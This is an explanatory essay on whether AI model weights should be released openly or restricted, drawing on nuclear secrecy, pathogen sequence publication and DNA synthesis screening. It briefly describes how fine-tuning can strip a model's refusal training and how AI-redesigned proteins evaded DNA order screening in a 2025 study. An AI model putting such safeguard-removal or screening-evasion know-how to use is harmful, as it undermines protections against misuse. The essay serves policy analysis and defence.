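# When to release AI model weights openly and when to restrict access: comparisons with nuclear secrets, biological sequences and the internet

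## Open weights, restricted access and dual-use knowledge

Open-weight release means publishing a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model as a file that anyone may download. The developer permanently gives up control of the model because no one can recall the copies. Other developers keep the file private and let outsiders use the model only through a website, an app or a paid connection. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about which models to release openly and which to restrict. They often base their arguments on what happened to earlier knowledge that could both help and harm: nuclear weapons designs, the genetic sequences of dangerous microbes, the protocols of the internet, and strong encryption.

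### What weights are

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, predicts the next piece of a text. It does this through a very long calculation that combines the text, converted into numbers, with a fixed set of other numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on enormous quantities of text, automatically adjusting them slightly whenever a prediction is wrong. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, says that training costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models.

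The developer ends up with a file. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, consists of 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At two bytes per number, the file is about 5.6 terabytes, and rounding each number more coarsely shrinks it to about 1.4 terabytes, as Wen Zhou (2026) reported for the Chinese technology site ITHome.

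Using a model without having its weights works like using a search engine. The user sends a request to the developer's computers, through a chat page or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests), and gets an answer back. The developer can therefore require an account, limit the number of requests, filter and record them, and block users. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) adds that users have to send any sensitive data outside their own systems, and that the model may change without notice.

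A downloaded model runs on a machine that the user owns or rents. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, gives one command to install a serving program and another to start the model. After that, the user can run the model without sending any requests to Moonshot.

The main obstacle to running a large open model is memory, since the machine has to hold all the weights at once. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, needs at least 405 gigabytes at one byte per weight. That takes eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost at least $200,000 before the cost of servers. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about seven times as large, so almost nobody will run it at home. But people can rent chips by the hour, and a small model of 8 billion weights derived from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal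 computer. Anyone can download an open model, but how easily they can run it depends on its size.

Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training on sample requests paired with the answers the fine-tuner wants. It adjusts the weights until the model gives similar answers, and it takes a small fraction of the data and computing used in the original training. Variants such as low-rank adaptation need even less computing, because they leave the original weights alone and train a small set of added numbers. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts in its house style. The same procedure can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because the developer also created that tendency through training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety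 training with changes that looked harmless.

### Open weights are usually not open source

Companies and journalists often call downloadable models "open source", a term that already had a settled meaning in software. Source code is the text that programmers write, and an open-source licence lets anyone read, alter and share it for any purpose. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) calls a model open-weight if anyone may download and run it, and open source if its training data and code are released as well. By this definition, OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, is open source, while Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi are open-weight.

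Full openness is rare among prominent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the account of its training data sought by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Licences also differ. DeepSeek's allows nearly everything. The licence for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, required businesses selling access to the model to make a separate agreement if their revenue exceeded $20 million, and Llama's terms forbid certain uses. Lambert does not count such licences as open source, and notes that courts have yet to test much of this.

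How much the missing pieces matter depends on the purpose. A scientist who wants to know where a model's biases came from, or whether the test questions were in its training data, needs that data, but someone who wants to misuse the model needs only the weights. A licence that forbids certain uses restrains only people who obey it, and Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work that their licence prohibited. For the question of harm, the important distinction is therefore between models whose weights are public and closed models, which outsiders can use only through a service that the developer controls. Developers can also grant partial access in several ways without making the weights public.

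### What changes when the weights are public

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models, and later writers have largely kept this list.

- Access is broad. A student can download a small model tonight without paying or asking anyone's permission. Restrictions on who may have the file tend not to hold: Meta meant its first LLaMA model for approved researchers, and copies were loose on the internet by March 2023.
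- Users can customise the model far more freely than a hosted service would let them. That matters most where no company sees a market. Mozilla's example is a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language.
- The model can run locally and in private. Mozilla also describes East African farmers who check their cassava plants for disease with a phone camera. The whole model fits on the phone, so it works even where there is no mobile coverage. Hospitals and banks have a different reason for wanting the same thing, since they often may not send their records to an outside company.
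- Nobody can recall it. Suppose a shop builds its customer-service assistant on a downloaded model and the developer then discovers a security flaw. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the shop's copy keeps the flaw until somebody at the shop replaces it.
- The developer cannot monitor use. A swindler who has a hosted model write a thousand fraudulent emails leaves a record and may lose the account. On the swindler's own computer there is neither a record nor an account.

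The first three, which seem to be benefits, overlap with the last two, which seem to be risks. Customisation, for example, includes removing safeguards. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models on their own machines, found that some members deliberately sought models without oversight or built-in refusals. They regarded commercial services as opaque, unstable and invasive of privacy, and they rejected the idea that a company should decide what they may ask.

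Some monitoring and control remain possible after weights are released. Many people run open-weight models on commercial hosting platforms, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that a platform knows which models its customers are using, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with it. Hosting sites can also take down a file, which is enough to deter casual users. But release remains largely irreversible. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists what a developer can still do while the weights are private: update the safety filters, revoke access, watch for patterns of misuse, or switch off the whole system. Publication removes all of these options for every copy that others hold, so the developer has to consider the risks beforehand.

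### Dual-use knowledge and what can be controlled

Knowledge is dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. The standard example, given in the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), is research that can lead to medicines and can also help someone develop biological or chemical weapons. AI models are dual-use too. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the engineers who fix them and the attackers who exploit them, and it may be impossible to tell from a request which of the two sent it. Any restriction on such knowledge therefore also limits what legitimate users can do.

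The case for restricting access also depends on what is being restricted. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes dangerous ideas from dangerous data. An idea, such as the thought that a fission reaction could power a bomb, can do harm even without details. Secrecy protects it only until someone else thinks of it. Data are specific, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. They are much harder to discover independently, so secrecy can work for longer, but anyone who obtains them still needs skill, equipment and ingredients to use them.

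The comparison also includes finished tools and physical materials. People can use a finished tool without understanding it, so a program that breaks into computers is dangerous even in the hands of someone who could never have written it. A physical material, such as enriched uranium, is scarce and hard to make. Guards can lock it up, inspectors can weigh it, and a person who gives a kilogram away no longer has it.

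*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, discusses model weights alongside the design details of nuclear weapons, as sensitive information to be guarded against leaks. Like other data, weights can be copied at almost no cost, and the original stays in place. But the same paper observes that possessing the weights is enough to use and modify the AI. Someone who steals a bomb design, by contrast, still has to obtain plutonium. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) also contrasts fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once their weights are out.

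Weights seem best described as a finished tool that copies like data. This does not settle the dispute, for at least two reasons.

Model weights have many uses, unlike a blueprint for a particular weapon. The same file that can help an attacker can also draft contracts and tutor schoolchildren, and developers can't easily, if at all, remove the dangerous knowledge and release the rest. People who stress this generality see model weights as closer to a general-purpose computer than to a weapon design, and they expect restrictions to fall mostly on harmless users.

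Whether weights are more like a tool or like data also depends on the harm in question. If the fear is malicious software, the model's output is itself harmful, and the tool comparison fits. If the fear is a biological weapon, the output is advice, and the reader still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. For that purpose, weights look more like unusually helpful data, and controlling the remaining physical steps may still work. The largest models also need expensive chips, which governments can count, although people can avoid much of this control by using small models or rented machines.

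### Open-weight models in late 2026

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the strongest on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a publicly available closed model had first reached about three months earlier. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had been released two days before and was about six months behind by the same measure. Closed laboratories may have had better unreleased models. Amazon (2026) said it published Ergo's weights because customers had asked to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

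### Three precedents

People who want to keep the weights of the most capable models secret argue that some AI models warrant caution similar to that applied to nuclear weapons. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, under a category called Restricted Data.

Scientists publish most genetic sequences but restrict a few sequences and data sets that bear on dangerous pathogens. Some researchers would take the same middle course with AI models, deciding access to each one by what it enables people to do.

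Advocates of open release compare open weights to the internet's protocols, which engineers published for anyone to build on, and to strong encryption, which cryptographers published despite the objections of US security agencies. They expect open weights to bring similar gains in invention, privacy and security.

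## The case for secrecy, by comparison with nuclear weapons

The best-known person to compare open weights with nuclear weapons is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. Speaking in Toronto, he compared the open release of large models to "being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*).

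Hinton had already used the comparison in 2023 against Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun had asked whether open source could have prevented Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," Hinton joked in reply, in a post that Benzinga quoted. People who favour open release often expect well-meaning users to outnumber malicious ones and to have stronger tools. With nuclear weapons, those advantages would give little protection, because owning a large bomb does not stop a smaller one from destroying a city. If powerful AI models favour attackers in the same way, spreading them makes everybody less safe, even when most owners mean well.

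Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, worries more about a rival state. In March 2024 he asked the investor Marc Andreessen, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?", referring to the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs. Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, printed the exchange. Khosla called AI the more serious matter for national security because the US was in a "tech economic war" with China. He had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, so he stood to gain from restrictions on its open competitors. But Albergotti (2024), in *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI’s climate impact*, credits him with pioneering open-source software at the computer company Sun Microsystems, so a general dislike of openness does not explain his view.

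Andreessen answered by taking the comparison literally. The Manhattan Project had vetted its staff, watched them constantly and posted armed guards, whereas he assumed that China was downloading the American laboratories' work every night. He then called the idea absurd, because "AI isn't nukes, it's math". His point about security is fair, since a country that withholds its weights but guards them badly denies them to its own public without stopping a determined rival.

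Events since then have weakened Khosla's version of the argument. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had released models that came close to the leading American ones, and that Airbnb was running its customer-service chatbot on Alibaba's Qwen. American secrecy cannot deny China the models its own companies publish, but it can still protect whatever lead the best unpublished American models have. Hinton's argument does not depend on who is ahead, but it works only if every leading developer, including the Chinese ones, withholds its weights.

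### A proposal to classify AI research

The most detailed version of the comparison is in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), by Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could escape human control. They examine two policies. Under approval regulation, a developer would have to satisfy a government agency that a model is safe before releasing it, whether as a download or through an API. Under research classification, agencies could declare certain kinds of AI research secret, including work by universities and private companies, and publishing it would carry the same penalties as publishing other classified information. Their precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, the law behind American nuclear secrecy. Mark and Scher consider both policies sound but do not specifically endorse making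 them a priority. Either policy would require Congress to pass a new law, and free-speech law would make research especially hard to classify.

Classification would cover training methods as well as finished models, because a paper on a better method helps other people build comparable models. Mark and Scher liken chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb, and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. If they are right, a government that restricted weights but let every training method circulate would still be helping others build their own models, much as publishing weapons research would help them build bombs.

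The case for secrecy rests largely on the fact that a government can publish a secret later but cannot take back what it has published. Mark and Scher add that regulators have usually waited for a disaster before acting. The US, for example, created its aviation agency after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that with a system more intelligent than people, a response after the disaster may come too late. So there is some reason to delay release when nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is, even if most models turn out to be harmless.

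### How nuclear secrecy worked

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before any government asked them to. Early in 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin had split uranium atoms, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues in America, Britain and France to stop publishing results that might help Nazi Germany build a bomb. The attempt soon failed, because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its finding that a splitting uranium atom releases further neutrons, which makes a chain reaction possible, and the Americans then published theirs. In 1940, with Europe at war, physicists in the US tried again, and this time they and the journals held back papers on fission.

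One of those papers may have mattered a great deal. The kind of nuclear reactor that makes plutonium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. American measurements showed that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a cheap form of carbon, would work well. German scientists made similar measurements, got a wrong answer and ruled graphite out. They turned to heavy water, which is rare, and never obtained enough. Mark and Scher quote Arvin Quist of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who concludes in a history of classification that the German programme might have gone quite differently had its scientists seen the American result.

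The graphite case is probably the best single example of secrecy working, but how much secrecy contributed is uncertain. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle realised in 1941 that impurities could explain the bad graphite measurement, and the cost of very pure graphite also counted against using it. If secrecy helped, it did so by leaving a rival's mistake uncorrected for longer. Secrecy also drew attention to the work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission had vanished from American and British journals, concluded that those countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one too.

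On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released a book-length account of the atomic bomb project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. The Smyth Report explained the physics of fission and described how to produce enriched uranium and plutonium, but it left out how the bombs worked. It did not mention implosion, the method used at Nagasaki, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium to start a runaway chain reaction. Thousands of scientists were about to go home and talk, and the report was partly meant to protect the remaining secrets by setting out what they could discuss. Other governments could also learn from it which methods had succeeded, and a Russian translation soon appeared.

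The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned wartime practice into permanent law. It moved control of nuclear weapons from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the category of Restricted Data, which covers atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use to generate power. Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but anything that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody works it out, even if that person has no connection with the government and has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call this information "born secret". The Act also stopped the United States from sharing it with allies. Britain had sent scientists to the Manhattan Project but had to develop its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

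The United States loosened nuclear secrecy in the 1950s. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, a policy called Atoms for Peace. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let American companies use Restricted Data to build power reactors. Mark and Scher explain that the Act also relaxed the test for declassification. Officials had previously had to find that publication would not harm the common defence, but now had to find only that it would create no "undue risk". At a conference in Geneva in 1955, the US and other countries released a large amount of reactor science. Weapon designs stayed secret, and the 1954 Act made this explicit by adding the word "design" to the definition of Restricted Data.

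The new openness helped India make the plutonium for its nuclear test of 1974. India produced it in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and separated it with a chemical process that the US had declassified. But withholding this technology would have denied nuclear power and medical isotopes to most of the world. Even with nuclear technology, governments ended up publishing most of the science and keeping a smaller core secret.

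### How well the secrets held

Weapons designers at what is now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California tested whether an "Nth country", meaning whichever state might next seek nuclear weapons, could design a bomb without help from spies. In 1964 they gave the job to two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons. Robert Selden joined later and completed the work with Dobson.

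The physicists could use computers and published books and papers, but no classified information. To test an arrangement of explosives, they described the experiment in writing, and the laboratory's experienced designers calculated the result for them. Dobson and Selden decided that a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, would be too easy to be interesting, and chose plutonium implosion. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design detailed enough for a workshop to build from. The government later released the report with much of the text blacked out. Dobson and Selden have said they were told that the bomb would have worked, with an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

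The physicists had some advantages that a new nuclear state might lack. The laboratory paid them to work undisturbed, and its staff, in effect, ran their experiments for them. They also started with two decades of openly published physics, including the Smyth Report and the releases of the 1950s. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of secrecy in 1940, when the basic facts were new. It suggests that by the mid-1960s, secrecy about a simple fission bomb would delay another country only by the few years a few physicists needed to design one.

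In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, made the same point in public by designing an atomic bomb on paper for a physics assignment, using only public information. The government classified the result. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, quote Phillips's stated purpose, which was to show that if a below-average physics student could do it, the government needed "stronger safeguards" on the manufacture and use of plutonium. Nobody built the device, so his design is weaker evidence than the Livermore design, which specialists had evaluated.

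The hydrogen bomb was a better-kept secret. The weapon uses an ordinary atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion. The difficulty is making the atomic bomb's energy compress the fuel for the larger explosion before everything blows apart. In 1979 Howard Morland, a writer with no access to classified documents, worked out the principle from public sources and interviews with scientists and government employees. He wrote it up for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, and the government sued to stop publication.

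The government conceded that much of the information in the article was already public. It argued that the article was dangerous because it explained concepts that nobody had previously disclosed "in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren accepted that nobody would build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. In March 1979 he granted a preliminary injunction, which barred the magazine from printing the article while the case continued.

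The injunction held for about six months. During the magazine's appeal, a researcher found reports containing sensitive weapons information on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first bombs. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, then wrote a long letter covering much of the same material as Morland. The *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published it on 16 September. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November. No higher court ever ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

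The lawsuit made the secret harder to keep, because it confirmed that Morland's account was worth suppressing and drew in people like Hansen who might otherwise have paid no attention. Mark and Scher describe a similar problem in ordinary prosecutions for leaks. These can force the government to reveal more secrets as evidence, so officials often prefer to deal with a leak quietly. Still, the secret had survived for more than a quarter of a century after the first hydrogen bomb test, and there is no public evidence that Morland's article enabled any country to build a bomb.

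### Secrecy or scarce material?

Mark and Scher observe that nine states have nuclear weapons and that no terrorist group is publicly known to have obtained one. They cautiously suggest that secrecy may have contributed indirectly to this. The experiences of Dobson, Selden and Phillips point to a different explanation, that would-be bomb makers usually lack the uranium or plutonium. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, drew this lesson for AI at a conference in August 2026, observing that scientists generally publish nuclear physics openly while governments tightly control materials such as uranium (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*).

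The Manhattan Project's spending supports Li on this. More than four-fifths of its roughly $2 billion went to the sites that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% went to Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. Even a perfect design would therefore save a group only a small part of the cost. The factories are also large and hard to hide, and inspectors can measure their output. Treaties and alliances explain some of the limited spread of nuclear weapons too, since countries such as Japan and Germany could make the material but have chosen not to build weapons.

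But fissile material is scarce partly because governments keep the best ways of making it secret. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands, where they were used to make civilian fuel. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate the kind of uranium that bombs need. The designs helped Pakistan become a nuclear power, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. That leak probably did more to spread nuclear weapons than Morland, Phillips and Hansen put together. On this record, the best policy seems to be to control materials above all, and to keep secrets mainly where they stop people from making more of those materials.

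### Matching the parts to AI

Mark and Scher compare AI research to nuclear science and chips to fissile material. Their comparison can be extended to model weights, which are the finished product and so correspond to the bomb.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI | How it passes to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design knowledge | Weapon physics and drawings | Research papers and training methods | Copying, in both cases |
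| Scarce material | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | Physical delivery, in both cases |
| Finished product | A bomb | Trained weights | Physical delivery for a bomb, copying for weights |

AI research papers are fairly comparable to knowledge of nuclear weapon design. Much of the basic science of AI is public, as the science of fission was in 1940, and the leading companies already keep many of their newest methods secret for commercial reasons. Enforcing secrecy by law would be harder than it was for nuclear research. Mark and Scher note that a person can both share AI research and start developing AI on a home computer. They also cite Jack Teixeira, who leaked secret military documents in an online chat room in 2023, as a sign of how difficult the internet has made it to keep secrets.

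Governments can count and track chips, as they can fissile material. But physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a given bomb, while no one knows of a comparable minimum for AI. Mark and Scher point to research suggesting that better algorithms and cheaper computing will let people develop capable models on less specialised hardware. A new training method can thus replace some of the chips, so controlling chips alone will gradually become less effective. This strengthens the case for classifying research, because a secret algorithm keeps the material scarce, much as a secret centrifuge design does.

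Unlike a bomb, a finished model can be copied, so a thief who obtains the weights can pass them on to a million people within a day. Training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips for months, but someone who downloads it needs only enough chips to run it. Publishing the weights therefore lets people bypass the need for scarce materials, which was the main physical barrier in the nuclear case. In this respect, Hinton's comparison with a bomb on a shop shelf, if anything, understates the problem, because a shop has limited stock while weights can be copied indefinitely.

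The same ease of copying makes secrecy fragile. A guard who loses one kilogram of plutonium out of a thousand has still protected most of it, but a developer that loses one copy of its weights has failed completely. Secrecy also achieves little once another company publishes an equally capable model. Only a few governments had to keep nuclear secrets, and each had its own reasons to do so once it had the bomb, whereas AI developers often have a commercial reason to publish.

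The strength of the comparison with a bomb also depends on the kind of harm. It is strongest for cybersecurity, and R&D World places Hinton's objection to publishing weights among worries of that kind. It is weakest for nuclear weapons, because a terrorist who downloads a model that can design a bomb is in roughly the same position as Dobson and Selden in 1967, who had a good set of drawings but no plutonium.

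The nuclear record therefore strongly supports secrecy for a model that is dangerous by itself, provided that nobody else has published an equivalent one. It supports secrecy much less for a model that is dangerous because of what people can learn from it, if governments can still control the materials needed to apply that knowledge.

### Weights that could already be "born secret"

American law may already restrict some weights. Zhang and Henderson, who work on AI and law at Princeton, start from the rule that Restricted Data is secret however it comes into existence, so a model's answer may be Restricted Data if it contains real instructions for building a nuclear weapon. Showing that the model had pieced the answer together from public sources would not help the developer, because *The Progressive* lost its first hearing on that point.

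When a company keeps its weights private, it can filter out dangerous answers before they reach anyone, so perhaps only the answers would count as secret. Once the weights are public, nobody can rely on such a filter. Zhang and Henderson reason that if users can retrieve nuclear information from a downloadable model, the weights that hold it, or possibly the whole model, may have been born secret when training put the information there. A company could in principle create a nuclear secret without noticing and then publish it.

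The Act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the US or "with reason to believe" that someone will use it to do so, and the government can ask a court to stop anyone about to break the law. In the *Progressive* case, according to Zhang and Henderson, Judge Warren more or less inferred the necessary belief from the harmfulness of the information. AI companies would be in a weaker position than the magazine, since several have publicly warned that their models might help people build such weapons. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to such risks than it had been a year earlier.

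No court has tested this reading, and the *Progressive* ruling does not bind other courts. Researchers cannot reliably find which of a model's weights store a particular fact, so a court that wanted to restrict only the nuclear information would probably have to restrict the whole model. To check whether a model's bomb design is correct, developers need somebody who already knows the secret, and that person may not be free to tell them. Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to publish thresholds and set up a clear process for checking models before release, open to small developers as well as to the few large companies that can consult officials privately.

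The argument also covers very little of what people fear from open models. Restricted Data is a nuclear category with no counterpart for computer viruses or germs. Even within that category, Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right approach. Morland and Phillips reached their results without AI. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people can soon get the same results from a model, governments might do better to concentrate on the later steps in making a weapon, which for a nuclear weapon means above all controlling uranium and plutonium.

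## The case for graded restriction, by comparison with biological sequences

Biologists publish nearly all of their data, including data on deadly microbes. Anyone can download the complete genomes of the smallpox and Ebola viruses from GenBank, the US government's public sequence database, without registering. A genome is an organism's full set of genetic instructions, which a computer stores as a string of letters. Governments, journals and scientists have restricted only a few sequences and results, usually after considering each one separately. Supporters of graded restriction would treat AI models in much the same way.

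Biology looks more dangerous than nuclear physics in some ways, because laboratories can order DNA by post but not plutonium, and a virus multiplies once it infects someone. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made this argument in the *New York Times* in October 2005, after scientists published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. They regarded the genome as a weapon design and thought publishing it was more dangerous than publishing plans for an atomic bomb. There is still no public evidence that anyone has misused the genome, though this may only mean that few people have both the skill and the wish to do so.

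### Deciding what to publish

The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 50 million people. Jeffery Taubenberger's team at the US Armed Forces Institute of Pathology recovered fragments of the virus from preserved tissue and from a victim buried in frozen ground in Alaska. By 2005 they had sequenced the whole genome, and Terrence Tumpey at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used it to rebuild the live virus and test it in mice. The US health secretary asked a new advisory board on biosecurity to review the work, and its members voted unanimously for publication. They expected the sequence to help scientists recognise dangerous features in new strains and prepare vaccines. The risk also seemed limited, because related viruses had left many people partly immune and existing drugs appeared to work against the virus.

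The same board reached a different conclusion in 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections. In December the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings but leave out the methods and the specific mutations. Scientists with a good reason, such as watching for those mutations in wild birds, would get the full details privately.

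Nobody found a workable way to do this. Export controls and freedom-of-information law made it hard for US officials to send the details to selected scientists abroad while withholding them from everyone else. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by influenza specialists, favoured full publication after a delay. Fouchier clarified that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board then reviewed revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were published in full by June.

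The attempt to redact the papers came late, since both experiments were complete and Fouchier had already described his at a conference. It also required a system for sharing the redacted details with only selected people, which nobody had built. AI developers who wait until a model is finished before considering who may have it could face the same problem.

Withholding worked better in 2013, when Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health described what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. No antitoxin was known to work against it. After consulting federal officials, they published their findings without the gene's sequence. Federal scientists later showed that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin, and the sequence became public. The delay kept other laboratories from checking the claim that the toxin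 was new, and it turned out to be a hybrid of known types. But the restriction covered only one gene and, unlike the plan for the H5N1 papers, had a clear condition for ending.

### Registered access

Registration is a middle option between publication and secrecy. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus genomes, opened in 2008 after Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1 samples, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Users must register with an institutional email address and accept the terms of use before they can see any data (Carter and Butchello, 2026, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*). Under the terms, users must credit the laboratories that supplied the data and may not pass the data on.

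GISAID adopted these rules to protect contributors, and an email check would hardly stop a determined attacker. But registration can sometimes increase sharing. Scientists deposited millions of coronavirus genomes in GISAID during the COVID-19 pandemic, many of which they might not have put in GenBank. Registration also gives the database's managers power over researchers. In 2023 GISAID briefly suspended several scientists who had analysed Chinese data from the Wuhan market where many early COVID-19 cases occurred.

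### Screening DNA orders

In January 2018, the virologist David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta published a paper on how they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox that may be extinct in nature, from DNA fragments bought from a commercial supplier for about $100,000. They hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics said the paper would help people make smallpox, which the world had eradicated by 1980. The smallpox genome was already in GenBank, so the sequence itself was no longer the issue. The dual-use research committee at the journal *PLOS ONE* examined the paper and decided that the benefits outweighed the risks, partly because the methods were already largely known.

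Even if dangerous sequences are already public, governments can still control the step at which someone turns a sequence into DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with a database of known dangerous sequences before making it. Carter and Butchello explain that for a harmless order, suppliers usually just check that the customer belongs to an institution. If the order resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, they often ask for documents and signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) describe such screening as near a "material choke point". Screening works the same way whether the customer got the sequence from GenBank, a colleague or an AI model.

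US suppliers of synthetic DNA screened orders voluntarily for years. The government announced requirements for federally funded buyers in 2024, but an executive order in May 2025 put those requirements on hold for revision. On 5 November 2026 the government issued a new policy (Wang Fang 2026, *China Science Daily*, citing a report in *Science*). The policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days.

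Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Other specialists Wang quotes point out large gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology notes that the rules cover only sequences of at least 50 letters and only federally funded scientists. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that they leave out benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that biologists can modify existing DNA without ordering a new sequence. The agency enforcing the rules, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has no assured budget for the work.

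Congress would have to extend the DNA screening rules beyond federal grantees, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, urges in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, was introduced in January 2026 and sent to committee. It would direct the Commerce Department to write regulations on the security of DNA synthesis. Abroad, the UK published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also describes efforts in New Zealand, and suggests that American rules may spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want to sell to American laboratories.

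AI can weaken screening, because software that looks for known dangerous sequences can miss a protein that an AI tool has redesigned to do the same job with a different sequence. Microsoft researchers tested this weakness in a 2025 study in *Science*. According to a summary in Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, simple proteins redesigned to evade screening often still worked in laboratory tests, but enzymes failed. Microsoft withheld the data and tools that could help someone evade screening. Carter and Butchello report that it worked with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, to offer them through tiered access. This is roughly what the US board had wanted for the H5N1 papers.

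### Leaving viruses out of Evo 2

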